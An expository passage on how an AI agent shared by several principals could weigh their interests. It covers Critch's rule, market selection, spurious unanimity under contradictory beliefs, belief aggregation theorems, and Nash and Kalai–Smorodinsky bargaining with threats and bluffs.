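Luck can matter even more in a large group. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that a market with infinitely many traders can favor lucky traders with wrong beliefs over accurate ones. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 20 times, and each of the roughly one million possible sequences of heads and tails has one principal who is certain it will occur. One of them will be right about every toss. A principal who correctly thought the coin was fair gave that sequence a chance of about one in a million, so the lucky guesser now has about a million times as much weight. An AI that served a whole population by this rule might need protection against such guesses.

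Market selection can also fail in an *incomplete market*, where people cannot trade on every risk they face. Blume and Easley describe a trader who is too optimistic, so saves too much and comes to own nearly everything. Beker (2016) reports in *The Market Selection Hypothesis* that they also give an example in which a trader with correct beliefs loses everything. A shared agent could have a similar problem if its contract let it respond to only some of what it observes. The outcome might then not be Pareto optimal, in which case the rule for the weights would no longer apply.

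### When the loser wants to leave

In 2018 Desai and colleagues tested how the shift looks to the principal who is losing influence. They added a second goal to FrozenLake, a standard simulation in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would go as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing and sending the agent to a neighboring square instead.

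In a world where moves never failed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, while Principal 2 had given them a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The ratio of their weights had therefore shifted by a factor of about 6 in Principal 1's favor, so equal starting weights would become 0.86 for Principal 1 and 0.14 for Principal 2.

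The researchers then put the agent in a world where moves could fail. The first move failed, which Principal 1 had considered impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero at once, as it would have even with a starting advantage of a million to one.

Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing principal expected at each point by running 100 simulations of the rest of the journey, in a world that worked as that principal believed, and averaging the rewards. Principal 2 thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the agent turned away, when the estimate dropped sharply. The earlier estimate was probably high because Principal 2 expected one move in five to fail, and a single failure would have given Principal 2 all the weight. Principal 1 lost hope as soon as the first move failed.

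The experiment is a small demonstration. One referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for more experiments, including some in which the agent cannot see everything, a case the theorem covers. Another doubted that people would accept such a deal, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to a more efficient one that favors somebody else.

Whether an owner who has lost influence is tempted to leave depends on what they still expect to gain by staying. Suppose each owner's share of every cake equals their current weight, and Bob could get 10% by leaving. Starting from equal weights, his share typically falls to 10% after about 27 cakes. But if he still believes that half the cakes will be red, he expects the weights to be equal again after about 25 more, so he may well stay.

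He is more likely to leave if he decides that Alice was right, because he then has no reason to expect to regain influence. The theorem leaves out such changes of mind, but an agreement may be most at risk when the losing principal starts to see the facts correctly. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case in which principals keep some control over the agent after it starts.

In the hotel example, Bob is tempted to stop the expansion even if he learns nothing new. After two years he has had the full benefit of the delay, and the agent is about to expand the hotel. In that year's money, letting the expansion go ahead is worth $2 million to him and stopping it for good is worth $4.5 million. If Alice expects him to stop it, she has no reason to agree to the delay and will hold out for expanding at once.

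## Whether agreement based on contradictory beliefs should count

The case for letting the weights move depends on both principals wanting the agreement when they sign it. Alice and Bob both want to bet on the cake, but only because they hold contradictory beliefs about its color, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. Several economists deny that such an agreement gives anyone else a reason to carry it out.

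### Spurious unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which means dying. A man who thinks he will win with probability *p* has an expected utility of *p* − 5(1 − *p*) from the duel, which is positive when *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer to fight. But their true chances of winning add up to 100%, so the duel can't be worth fighting for both of them, and at least one would back out if they agreed on the odds.

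In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997), Mongin (2015) calls agreement spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest love that way of life and expect it to survive. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar case, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each side thinks it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

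Mongin argues that a preference is not in itself a reason. Someone acting on other people's behalf has to consider why they want the bridge, and here their reasons contradict each other. The person acting for them has no obligation either to build the bridge or to leave it unbuilt.

Even small disagreements produce spurious agreement. Suppose Alice puts the chance that a cake is red at 70% and Bob puts it at 60%. Both expect red, so they won't both prefer a simple bet on the color to tossing a fair coin for the cake. But the robot could add a random draw that succeeds 77% of the time, giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and the draw succeeds, and giving it to Bob otherwise. Alice thinks this gives her a 53.9% chance of the cake and Bob thinks it gives him a 53.8% chance, so both prefer it to the coin toss. Mongin shows that there is no limit to the number of such cases whenever two people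 have different beliefs and opposite preferences about some pair of outcomes, provided events can be divided finely enough.

### Why one agent cannot respect every agreement

In 1995 Mongin proved that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend straightforwardly to people with different beliefs. Suppose each person has a utility function and a set of probabilities, and the agent must also have one of each and prefer whatever everyone prefers. If people differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, the agent has to copy either one person's beliefs or one person's utility function. Under the stronger Pareto condition, where the agent must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody objects, no such agent exists.

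Suppose the robot can promise Alice a biscuit if the cake is red, or promise her one if it is green, and Bob doesn't care which. Alice prefers the first promise, so under the stronger condition the robot must prefer it too. That means it must consider red more likely than green. If the robot makes the same offer to Bob, it must consider green more likely than red. It can't do both, so it has to ignore either Alice or Bob.

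Critch's rule avoids Mongin's theorem by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world, which the theorem excludes. For example, a biscuit for Alice counts for more when the cake is red. The rule respects every agreement between the owners, including spurious ones, but the robot assigns no fixed value to a biscuit for Alice. According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up the Pareto principle than accept this.

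A more modest rule would defer to people only on matters that affect nobody else. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, shows that this rule can also lead to contradictory demands. In the following version of Mori's example, the cake has three possible colors and each owner wants a slice.

| | Red | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
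| Bob's probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Who gets a slice under plan F | Both | Alice | Neither |
| Who gets a slice under plan G | Neither | Bob | Both |

By Alice's probabilities, Bob has an even chance of a slice under either plan, so the choice affects only her. She wants F, which gives her a 3/4 chance instead of 1/4. By Bob's probabilities, Alice has an even chance under either plan, so the choice affects only him, and he wants G. Each could therefore claim the right to decide.

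### A second set of weights

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by narrowing the Pareto condition. Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the agent must be indifferent too.

They prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions, plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that sum to one.

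The part about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because options with agreed odds are lotteries. The part about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition applies only where people agree. If everyone gives an event a probability of one half, then everyone is indifferent between awarding a prize if the event happens and awarding it if the event doesn't. The agent must then be indifferent too, and if it would like to award the prize, it must also give the event a probability of one half.

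If events can be divided as finely as one likes, it follows that the agent's probability for any event depends only on the list of probabilities that people assign to that event. Along a straight line from one list to another, the agent's probability changes at a constant rate, just as its utility did in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. So the agent's probability must be a weighted sum of the people's probabilities.

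In the three-color example, both owners give green a probability of 1/4, so the robot must do the same. Its probability for red can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, depending on the weights. (The theorem also allows negative weights on beliefs, but further conditions exclude them.) Mori starts from a different assumption, that people have the final say over their own outcomes, but only where everyone agrees on the odds. Under this assumption too, the agent's beliefs are a weighted combination of theirs.

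The owners therefore have two sets of weights to choose. The weights on beliefs are easier to choose in one respect, because probabilities already share a scale and "equal weights" has a clear meaning. But equal weights would be a strange choice if one owner knew much more about cakes.

The weights on beliefs can also change. In the daily cakes example, Alice is certain that the chance of red is 70% and Bob is certain that it is 50%. A robot that starts with an equal average of their beliefs predicts red with a probability of 60%. If it then updates by Bayes' rule, its weights on their beliefs change by the same formula as the current weights in Critch's rule. After 100 cakes, 70 of them red, it puts the chance of red at almost exactly 70%. Its weights on their utilities stay the same, so Alice's accuracy gives her more influence over the robot's predictions without giving her more influence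 over who gets the cake.

The robot must average the owners' beliefs only once, at the start. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante point out that averaging people's updated beliefs usually gives a different answer from updating their average. If the robot took an equal average again after every cake, it would stay at 60%, because neither owner changes their mind.

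Averaging can also hide what people know. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it, and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and we ask each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, yet both must have drawn white balls, so the total is certainly even. The problem goes away if they hear each other's answers, which is one more reason for principals to talk before they sign.

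Pivato and Tchouante conclude that choosing weights on utilities is an ethical problem, that choosing beliefs is a problem about evidence, and that one theorem should not settle both. They apply unanimity only to events whose odds people nearly agree on even when their other beliefs differ widely, such as whether a late decimal digit of some measurement is even. This restricted condition is enough to show that the agent should maximize a weighted sum of utilities, but it places no constraint on the agent's beliefs. Owners could follow this approach by writing separate clauses about whose wishes count and whose forecasts the robot should use.

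### What the bet costs

A robot that has a single set of beliefs and weights the owners' utilities equally will split the cake, no matter how it weights their beliefs. This is because splitting gives the owners a total of 40 in either state, while the bet gives them 30.

The bet can also leave each owner worse off than splitting would. If the true chance of red is *q*, the bet is worth 30*q* to Alice and 30(1 − *q*) to Bob, while splitting is worth 20 to each. Both do better by splitting if *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the bet is better for one and worse for the other, so no value of *q* makes it better for both.

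Even if Alice is exactly right that the chance is 90%, the bet is wasteful. It is then worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob, while a lottery with a 70% chance of giving Alice everything and a 30% chance of splitting would be worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. Bob turns down the lottery only because he expects 27 from the bet.

In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this for people who share consumption over time. They assume that each additional unit of consumption is worth less than the one before, and that nobody considers any course of events impossible. If two people have different beliefs, a plan that is Pareto optimal by those beliefs and gives both of them something cannot be Pareto optimal under the true distribution, whatever that distribution is.

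The proof compares what an extra unit of consumption is worth to Alice with what it is worth to Bob. In a plan that is optimal by their own beliefs, the ratio of Alice's value to Bob's at any date equals a fixed number times Bob's probability for what has happened, divided by Alice's. In a plan that is optimal under one true distribution, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the ratio at a given date is the same whatever has happened. Because each person's probabilities sum to one, if Alice thinks one course of events more likely than Bob does, she must think another less likely. The first ratio therefore varies with what has happened, so no plan can be optimal in both senses.

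If the two people are also equally patient, a plan that is optimal under a true distribution never lets anyone's consumption shrink toward zero. Such a plan therefore can't include the steady loss of influence that Bob suffers when he is wrong.

This argument depends on people disliking extremes. If half a cake were worth only 15 to each owner, the bet and the split would have the same total, and splitting would not be better for both owners, whatever the true chance of red. The bet would move cake from one owner to the other, as a friendly bet moves money.

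### Tests for a bet

*Restricted Pareto* gives the agent a complete ranking of its options, but the owners have to supply both sets of weights. Two other proposals stay closer to the ordinary Pareto principle.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* accepts a change as an improvement if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs and would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. The duel and the cake bet both fail the second condition. So does any pure bet between people who start with holdings that don't depend on the event and who don't like risk for its own sake. To prefer the bet under a shared belief, each of them would have to expect to end up with more than they started with, and those expectations would add up to more than there is.

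The test allows some deals between people who disagree. Suppose Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will make $10 million, while Barry gives it a 30% chance. Barry puts up the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit. By his estimate he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1, or $0.8 million on average, and Agnes doesn't have to risk her own money. Either person's belief justifies the deal for both, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

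The second test requires that, for every way of weighting the people affected, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state of the world. The cake bet fails because, with equal weights, it lowers the total from 40 to 30 in both states. Applying the test doesn't require knowing what anyone believes, which helps when people have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

The test has a loophole. Suppose Alice and Bob are both certain that the cake isn't blue, and they add a clause to their bet giving each of them a whole cake if it is. A shared belief that the cake is probably blue would make both prefer the bet, so the bet passes. The paper accepts that the list of possible states needs care, but it defends looking beyond people's actual beliefs because, when those beliefs contradict each other, at least one person must be wrong and they may all be.

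Another drawback, Blume and colleagues note, is that the resulting ranking can be intransitive. One belief may justify moving from the first plan to the second, and another may justify moving from the second to the third, while no belief justifies moving straight from the first to the third.

Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a *belief-neutral* test, which considers every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. Here, that means every chance of red from 10% to 90%. A plan is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some other plan would be better for at least one party and no worse for the others. It is efficient if there is no such alternative under any of these beliefs. The cake bet is inefficient because some lottery beats it at every chance of red, as in the example with 27 and 6. Splitting is efficient. The blue-cake clause makes no difference, since any average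 of two zero probabilities is zero.

But the belief-neutral test doesn't rank splitting above the bet, because Alice would do better from the bet if the chance of red were 90%. Blume and colleagues call rankings of this type "incredibly incomplete", since they rank one plan above another only if it is better for everyone under every belief considered. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong also offer a version that compares weighted sums of utilities. With equal weights, splitting then beats the bet by 40 to 30 under every belief, but the parties must again choose weights.

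### When beliefs are vague

People seldom have an exact probability in mind. Suppose Alice considers any chance of red from 40% to 90% plausible, Bob considers any chance from 10% to 60% plausible, and each prefers one plan to another only if it is better across the whole range. Neither would then choose the bet over splitting. If the chance of red is 40%, for example, Alice expects only 12 from the bet.

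Eric Danan and colleagues proved in 2016 that vagueness also makes the full Pareto principle easier to satisfy. The agent can give weight to both owners as long as their ranges overlap, but it must then use only probabilities that both consider plausible, here 40% to 60%.

Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that this escape works in fewer cases than it seems to. If people can find some probabilities for an event more plausible than others, everyone can have a positive weight only if at least one probability is most plausible to all of them. If Alice finds 51% most plausible and Bob finds 49% most plausible, the agent has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise.

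People can agree spuriously even when their probability ranges are identical. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider two politicians who both put the chance of some event between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the second −70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't. The status quo gives each 0. At the probability in the range that favors them most, each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so neither is willing to call the status quo at least as good. If society had to respect this shared doubt, it couldn't call the status quo at least as good either, although the reform lowers the total by 40 whether or not the event happens.

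Kurata and Nakamura prove that respecting all such doubts forces society to ignore some people's tastes, unless everyone shares one precise belief. They then limit the requirement to options on which people's tastes agree. Society's utility function is again a weighted sum, and for every combination of beliefs that individuals find plausible, society must keep some mixture of them. For example, if one person's range is 60% to 80% and the other's is 20% to 30%, society can't simply adopt 80%. The weights in each mixture remain open. (Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a counterpart for people who agree on the odds but are unsure of their own tastes.)

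### Letting people bet anyway

These objections don't give a robot's designer the authority to overrule its owners. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it. Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle, a rule about what an observer should prefer, from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them. He doubts that spurious agreement is enough to discredit democratic sovereignty. Owners who sign a contract have also made a decision, so the case for respecting it doesn't rest only on their shared preference.

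Alice and Bob can also walk away, since an even split may be worth less to them than not sharing at all. If a designer refuses the bet to protect them, the result may be two robots or, for the two nations, a race. Refusing might not prevent the bet either, since Alice and Bob could agree beforehand that the loser will hand over their half.

The designer also doesn't know who is right. Splitting is better for both owners only if the true chance of red is in the middle third. Otherwise, it leaves the more accurate owner worse off. The range is much narrower in an example from Blume and colleagues, where two traders with logarithmic utility of consumption put the chance of an event at 60% and 40%. An equal division is better for both than the market outcome only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Blume and colleagues see no reason to think that market designers know the odds better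 than traders do, so they simulate many possible truths and count a restriction on trade as promising if it helps under a wide range of them.

The case for refusing a bet is stronger when the people who agree to it are not the ones who would lose. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* makes this argument about pension funds, where two managers who disagree can gamble away their members' savings by betting against each other. A government that shares an AI system with a rival would similarly risk its citizens' interests on its own forecasts, which many of them may not accept. It seems reasonable to ask such principals to identify a single belief under which the deal is good for both sides.

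Critch worried that people would sign without realizing they were betting. The same test could warn Alice and Bob, since it uses only their utilities to show that no shared forecast could make the deal attractive to both. They might still want the bet, and there is little reason to stop them when only a cake is at stake.

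## Setting the weights by bargaining power

If owners may make a bet that outsiders think foolish, they may also negotiate the starting weights. Each side asks for as much as it thinks it can get, and the side that can more easily do without a deal usually gets more. Bargaining theory turns this into a rule for setting the weights.

The rule starts from the *disagreement point*, the utilities the principals expect if they reach no agreement. Critch calls each party's part of it the "best alternative to negotiated agreement", a term from negotiation. Without a deal, the couple might end up with two robots and the two nations in a race. In a simple example, A and B share their beliefs and again choose among X, M and Z, whose utilities to A and B are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1). We first assume that each gets 0 without a deal.

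### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) argued that two rational parties will agree on whatever maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. M scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, an even chance of X or Z scores 0.25, and X and Z alone each score 0. Moving a tenth of the probability from M to X lowers the score to 0.39, and moving it to Z instead lowers the score to 0.40, so A and B settle on M.

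Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four conditions. In the wording of Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they are Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
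- Changing the zero point or unit of one party's utilities does not change the deal.
- If the parties would choose some outcome from a long list of options, they still choose it after other options drop off the list.

To see why only the product works, take the point with the highest product and pick units in which each party gains exactly 1 there. No other option can then give gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, with gains of 1 + *p* and 1 + *q*, where *p* + *q* is positive. The parties could mix in a small probability *e* of that option, and the product of their gains would be

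(1 + *ep*)(1 + *eq*) = 1 + *e*(*p* + *q*) + *e*²*pq*.

This is more than 1 when *e* is small enough, which contradicts the assumption that 1 is the maximum. So every available option lies in a symmetrical region where the gains add up to at most 2. If the whole region were available, the first two conditions would select a gain of 1 for each party. The fourth condition implies that the parties would make the same choice from the options they actually have.

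The same argument yields the weights. In the new units, the chosen point has the highest unweighted sum of gains. To get those units, we divided each principal's utilities by that principal's gain. In the original units, then, the agent maximizes a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is proportional to

1 / (that principal's gain from the agreement).

A gains 0.7 and B gains 0.6, so their implied weights are in the ratio 1/0.7 to 1/0.6, or 6/13 (about 0.46) for A and 7/13 for B. As under Segal's rule, if A multiplies all its utilities by ten, its weight relative to B's falls by a factor of ten, so the parties need no common scale.

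In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. The best deal gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5 on the arbitrary scales Nash assigns them, so the implied weights are 5 for Bill and 12 for Jack. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, or 10 and 12 after weighting, so Bill gives it to Jack. The box is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, or 20 and 12 after weighting, so Bill keeps it. Each of the other objects also goes to whoever values it more after weighting, as it would if an agent with those weights allocated them.

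### When one party can do better alone

Now suppose A could get 0.5 without a deal and B only 0.1. Under M they would gain 0.2 and 0.5, for a product of 0.1. They can raise the product slightly by giving A more. The product is highest under a lottery with an 11/12 chance of M and a 1/12 chance of X, which is worth 0.725 to A and 0.55 to B. The gains are then 0.225 and 0.45, so A's weight is twice B's, or 2/3.

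A's weight has gone up because A has less to gain. A party that loses little if the talks collapse can hold out for better terms, and the formula reflects this by dividing by that party's gain.

However, X and M tie at a weight of exactly 2/3, so an agent given only the weights might choose X, which gives B less than the 0.1 B would get by walking away. Critch lists this problem first among those his theorem leaves unsolved, and then lists the more general problem of selecting a particular point on a straight stretch of the frontier. He suggests altering the principals' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves, which would give different points different weights.

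Companies have another option, because they can pay each other. Suppose the utilities are profits in millions of dollars and neither company minds risk. Under Nash's solution, the agent then chooses M, which has the largest total profit, and the companies split the extra money equally. M brings in $1.3 million in total, compared with $0.6 million without a deal, so each company should gain $0.35 million. B pays A $0.15 million, which leaves A with $0.85 million and B with $0.45 million. A's stronger bargaining position affects only the payment, and the agent gives a dollar of profit the same weight whichever company earns it.

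### Other ways to divide the gains

Nash's symmetry condition expresses his assumption that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining. Dropping the condition gives a family of rules that raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying. With exponents of *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B, the implied weights are proportional to *p* divided by A's gain and 1 − *p* divided by B's. Kıbrıs describes *p* as A's bargaining power, but the theory includes no method for measuring it. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), A and B agree on M for any *p* from 0.4 to 0.7.

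Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's symmetry condition but replaced contraction independence. They objected that contraction independence makes removed options irrelevant, even though a party might have used them to argue for better terms. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept.

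The two rules can differ on who benefits from a new opportunity. Suppose the agent learns a policy, W, that gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.5. At each level of utility for A, the most B can get is now at least as high as before, and usually higher. Yet Nash's rule now selects W instead of M, so B's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both utilities rise from 0.64 to 0.67. Their replacement condition requires that a party never lose from new options that leave the other party's highest possible utility unchanged.

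With only the original three policies, the rules give A and B the following utilities:

| Rule | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.725, 0.55 |
| Nash, with *p* = 0.8 for A | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.28 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.77, 0.47 |

In four of the six cases A's implied weight is 2/3, although A's utility ranges from 0.725 to 0.86. The exceptions, both with disagreement at zero, are Nash (6/13) and Kalai–Smorodinsky (4/11). Two owners who agreed on a weight of 2/3 would still have most of their bargaining left to do, because that weight alone doesn't determine how much utility each of them gets.

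### Why the weights cannot be reused

The implied weights depend on what the agent can do. Suppose A and B bargain from (0, 0), settle on M, and build the implied weights into the agent, 6/13 for A and 7/13 for B. Then a part breaks and the agent can no longer carry out M. X now scores 6/13 and Z scores 7/13, so the agent does everything B's way because of a slight difference in weights that had nothing to do with choosing between X and Z. If A and B had bargained over X and Z alone, they would have agreed on a coin toss.

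Bargaining again would fix this, but the agent's choices would then not follow from a single set of preferences. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility can't prefer a coin toss between X and Z to both X and Z, yet both bargaining rules choose the toss over either one. Peitler and Schlag make the general point that neither rule's choices can always be the favorites of a single agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

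According to *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, the economist Lloyd Shapley treated such weights as something like exchange rates between the parties' utilities. The weights result from the bargain, as prices result from trading in a market. Converted at these rates, both parties' gains are equal (0.32 each when A and B agree on M), and the total is as large as it can be. Rachmilevitch reports Shapley's proof that, among solutions that don't depend on the units of utility, only Nash's has both properties.

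If the owners foresee that M might fail, they can bargain over complete policies that specify what to do in that case, and a single set of starting weights is then enough. Changes that nobody planned for are the problem, and a household robot that gets a software update every month will have many of them.

### The argument from consent

The best argument for letting power affect the weights appeals to what happens if the parties don't agree:

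1. A shared AI system needs the consent of each party that could otherwise go its own way.
2. A party consents only if it expects at least its disagreement utility.
3. If the talks fail, the parties may race to build separate systems, which could be much worse for everyone.

All three premises seem right for the two nations. The first fails if one party can build the system alone and impose it on the other, but then the system is not really shared. People sometimes turn down profitable offers they find insulting, or accept bad ones out of kindness, but this is consistent with the second premise if a principal's utility function describes what the principal really prefers, since it then covers such concerns.

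These premises support a minimum for each party. With the disagreement point at (0.5, 0.1), A's weight can't be below 4/11, because the agent would then choose Z and A would do better alone. It also can't be above 2/3, because the agent would then choose X and B would leave. These limits still permit any outcome on the frontier from (0.5, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.10), and the three premises give no reason to prefer one part of this range over another.

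Someone who wants power to determine the division as well needs a further premise, and Nash's four conditions could provide it. But Kıbrıs distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do, as Nash intended, from using it to recommend what an arbitrator should propose.

Models of haggling give some support to Nash's rule as a prediction. In one, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something, and the more patient they both are, the closer the result comes to the one Nash's rule predicts. Recommending the rule requires a separate argument, because the fact that A is likely to win better terms by holding out doesn't show that whoever drafts the contract should offer them.

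The danger of a race is a weak argument for setting the weights by bargaining power. Complicated talks are more likely to fail, so the danger favors any simple rule that both parties will accept, including an equal split. A worse race also lowers both parties' disagreement utilities, which widens the range of deals they both prefer to no deal.

Nash's rule also favors the party that fears the race less, so a government that thought carefully about the dangers of AI would get worse terms as a result. If a race is worth −1 to each party, the rule still picks M. But suppose a race is worth −1 to A and −9 to B, perhaps because B takes the risk of a catastrophe more seriously. Then X scores 2 × 9 = 18 and M scores 1.7 × 9.6 = 16.3, so the rule picks X and A gets everything.

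Risk aversion has a similar effect. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate for membership bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both are risk neutral, they agree on 1/2. If the candidate becomes risk averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3 under Nash's rule and to 0.38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The candidate therefore has a reason to hide its risk aversion, and in Kıbrıs's version of the game, its best strategy is to claim to be risk neutral whatever the Union reports.

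### Paperclips, staples and kidnappers

Guaranteeing each party a minimum may also conflict with maximizing a weighted sum. A commenter on Mennen's *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposed that an AI acting for humanity should leave nobody with lower expected utility than they would have without the AI.

One agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function for staples. Without the AI they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning, so the disagreement point is (0.3, 0.3). If the AI makes paperclips, the second agent's expected utility falls from 0.3 to 0. Making staples does the same to the first, and dividing the universe in half gives both 0. To leave neither worse off, the AI must choose at random between paperclips and staples, with a chance of paperclips between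 30% and 70%.

No weighted sum makes the AI prefer the fair lottery. If the agents' weights are equal, paperclips, staples and every lottery between them score 0.5, so the fair lottery at best ties. With any other weights, the AI strictly prefers to give one agent everything. To get around this, the commenters discussed tossing a coin first and then building an AI that maximizes only what the coin selects. That AI would be perfectly rational, and each agent would expect 0.5. The original commenter found this unsatisfying because the agents have to work out the fair lottery themselves and the resulting AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. The arrangement seems fine as a contract between two owners, as long as the loser can't switch the AI off after the toss.

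Another commenter thought the requirement itself was wrong. Suppose a kidnapper gets much of their utility from keeping somebody enslaved. Freeing the captive would make the kidnapper worse off, so a rule that protects everyone's current position would forbid the AI to do it unless it could compensate the kidnapper. Nash's solution has the same defect, because it never leaves a party worse off than at the disagreement point, no matter how that party got there.

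The reply was that if the designers want to stop people from shutting the project down, they must not leave those people worse off, and they can't choose who those people are. The guarantee could be limited to people who actually have the power to shut the project down. This answers the objection if the kidnapper is weak, but the guarantee would still let a kidnapper with an army keep the captive.

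The captive has no guarantee under this version, because the argument from consent applies only to those whose refusal matters. The same is true of future generations and most citizens of small countries. They may still get something if a more powerful party cares about them, but only as part of that party's utility.

The commenters also disagreed about how long a guarantee has to last. One argued that an AI could leave some people worse off provided that nobody could tell in advance who they would be, because everyone would still expect to benefit. The other answered that even someone who knows every detail of the AI's design must still expect to benefit. Otherwise people would do better to study the design first and try to shut the project down if they found they were going to lose.

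### Bluffs and threats

If a better alternative earns a higher weight, the parties have a reason to exaggerate their alternatives. Critch lists this incentive among the harder unsolved problems. Suppose the true disagreement point is (0, 0), but A claims to have an offer elsewhere worth 0.8. If B believes the claim, Nash's solution moves from M to a lottery worth 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B. If B also bluffs and claims an alternative worth 0.5, no policy satisfies both claims, because B can get at most 0.4 when A gets 0.8. The talks then fail and both get 0, although M would have given A 0.7 and B 0.6.

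A party can also improve its position by making the other's alternative worse. Nash's 1950 paper excluded this by assuming that neither party can affect the other without consent, which is untrue of two nations in a race. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats matter.

Suppose A will flood B's study if there is no deal, and the flood would be worth 0 to A and −9 to B. X now scores 1 × 9 = 9 and M scores 0.7 × 9.6 = 6.72, so the parties agree on X. A gets everything without flooding the study, because B believes the threat.

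A party that expects to bargain this way will prepare for it. Suppose the disagreement point is again (0.5, 0.1), and each party can spend 0.02 of its utility beforehand on a way to hurt the other if the talks fail. A's preparations would lower B's alternative from 0.1 to −0.3, and B's would lower A's from 0.5 to 0.3. The table gives A's utility and then B's under Nash's solution, after subtracting what they spent.

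| | B doesn't prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't prepare | 0.725, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.58 |
| A prepares | 0.805, 0.35 | 0.705, 0.53 |

Each party does better by preparing, whatever the other does. When both prepare, their threats cancel out and they sign the same agreement they would have signed without them, but each has wasted 0.02. In a real arms race the waste would be much larger, and some of the weapons might be used. Announcing early that bargaining power will determine the weights of a shared AI would give governments a reason to build up threats right away.

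Even after the parties sign the agreement, others can still threaten the agent itself. If they can copy or simulate it, they can find out whether it would give in, and threaten it only if it would. Critch warns that the parties might unwittingly choose a policy that is open to this kind of extortion, and he ranks the problem the hardest on his list.

### Whether power should count

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known moral defense of bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier's bargainers accept moral constraints, even if they are indifferent to one another, because each does better when everybody follows them. On this view, a party has no obligation to keep an agreement that leaves it worse off than it would be alone.

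Gauthier's disagreement point, though, leaves out anything a party gained by making others worse off, so neither the flood nor the kidnapper's captive would count in the negotiation. With the flood excluded, A and B go back to (0, 0) and agree on M.

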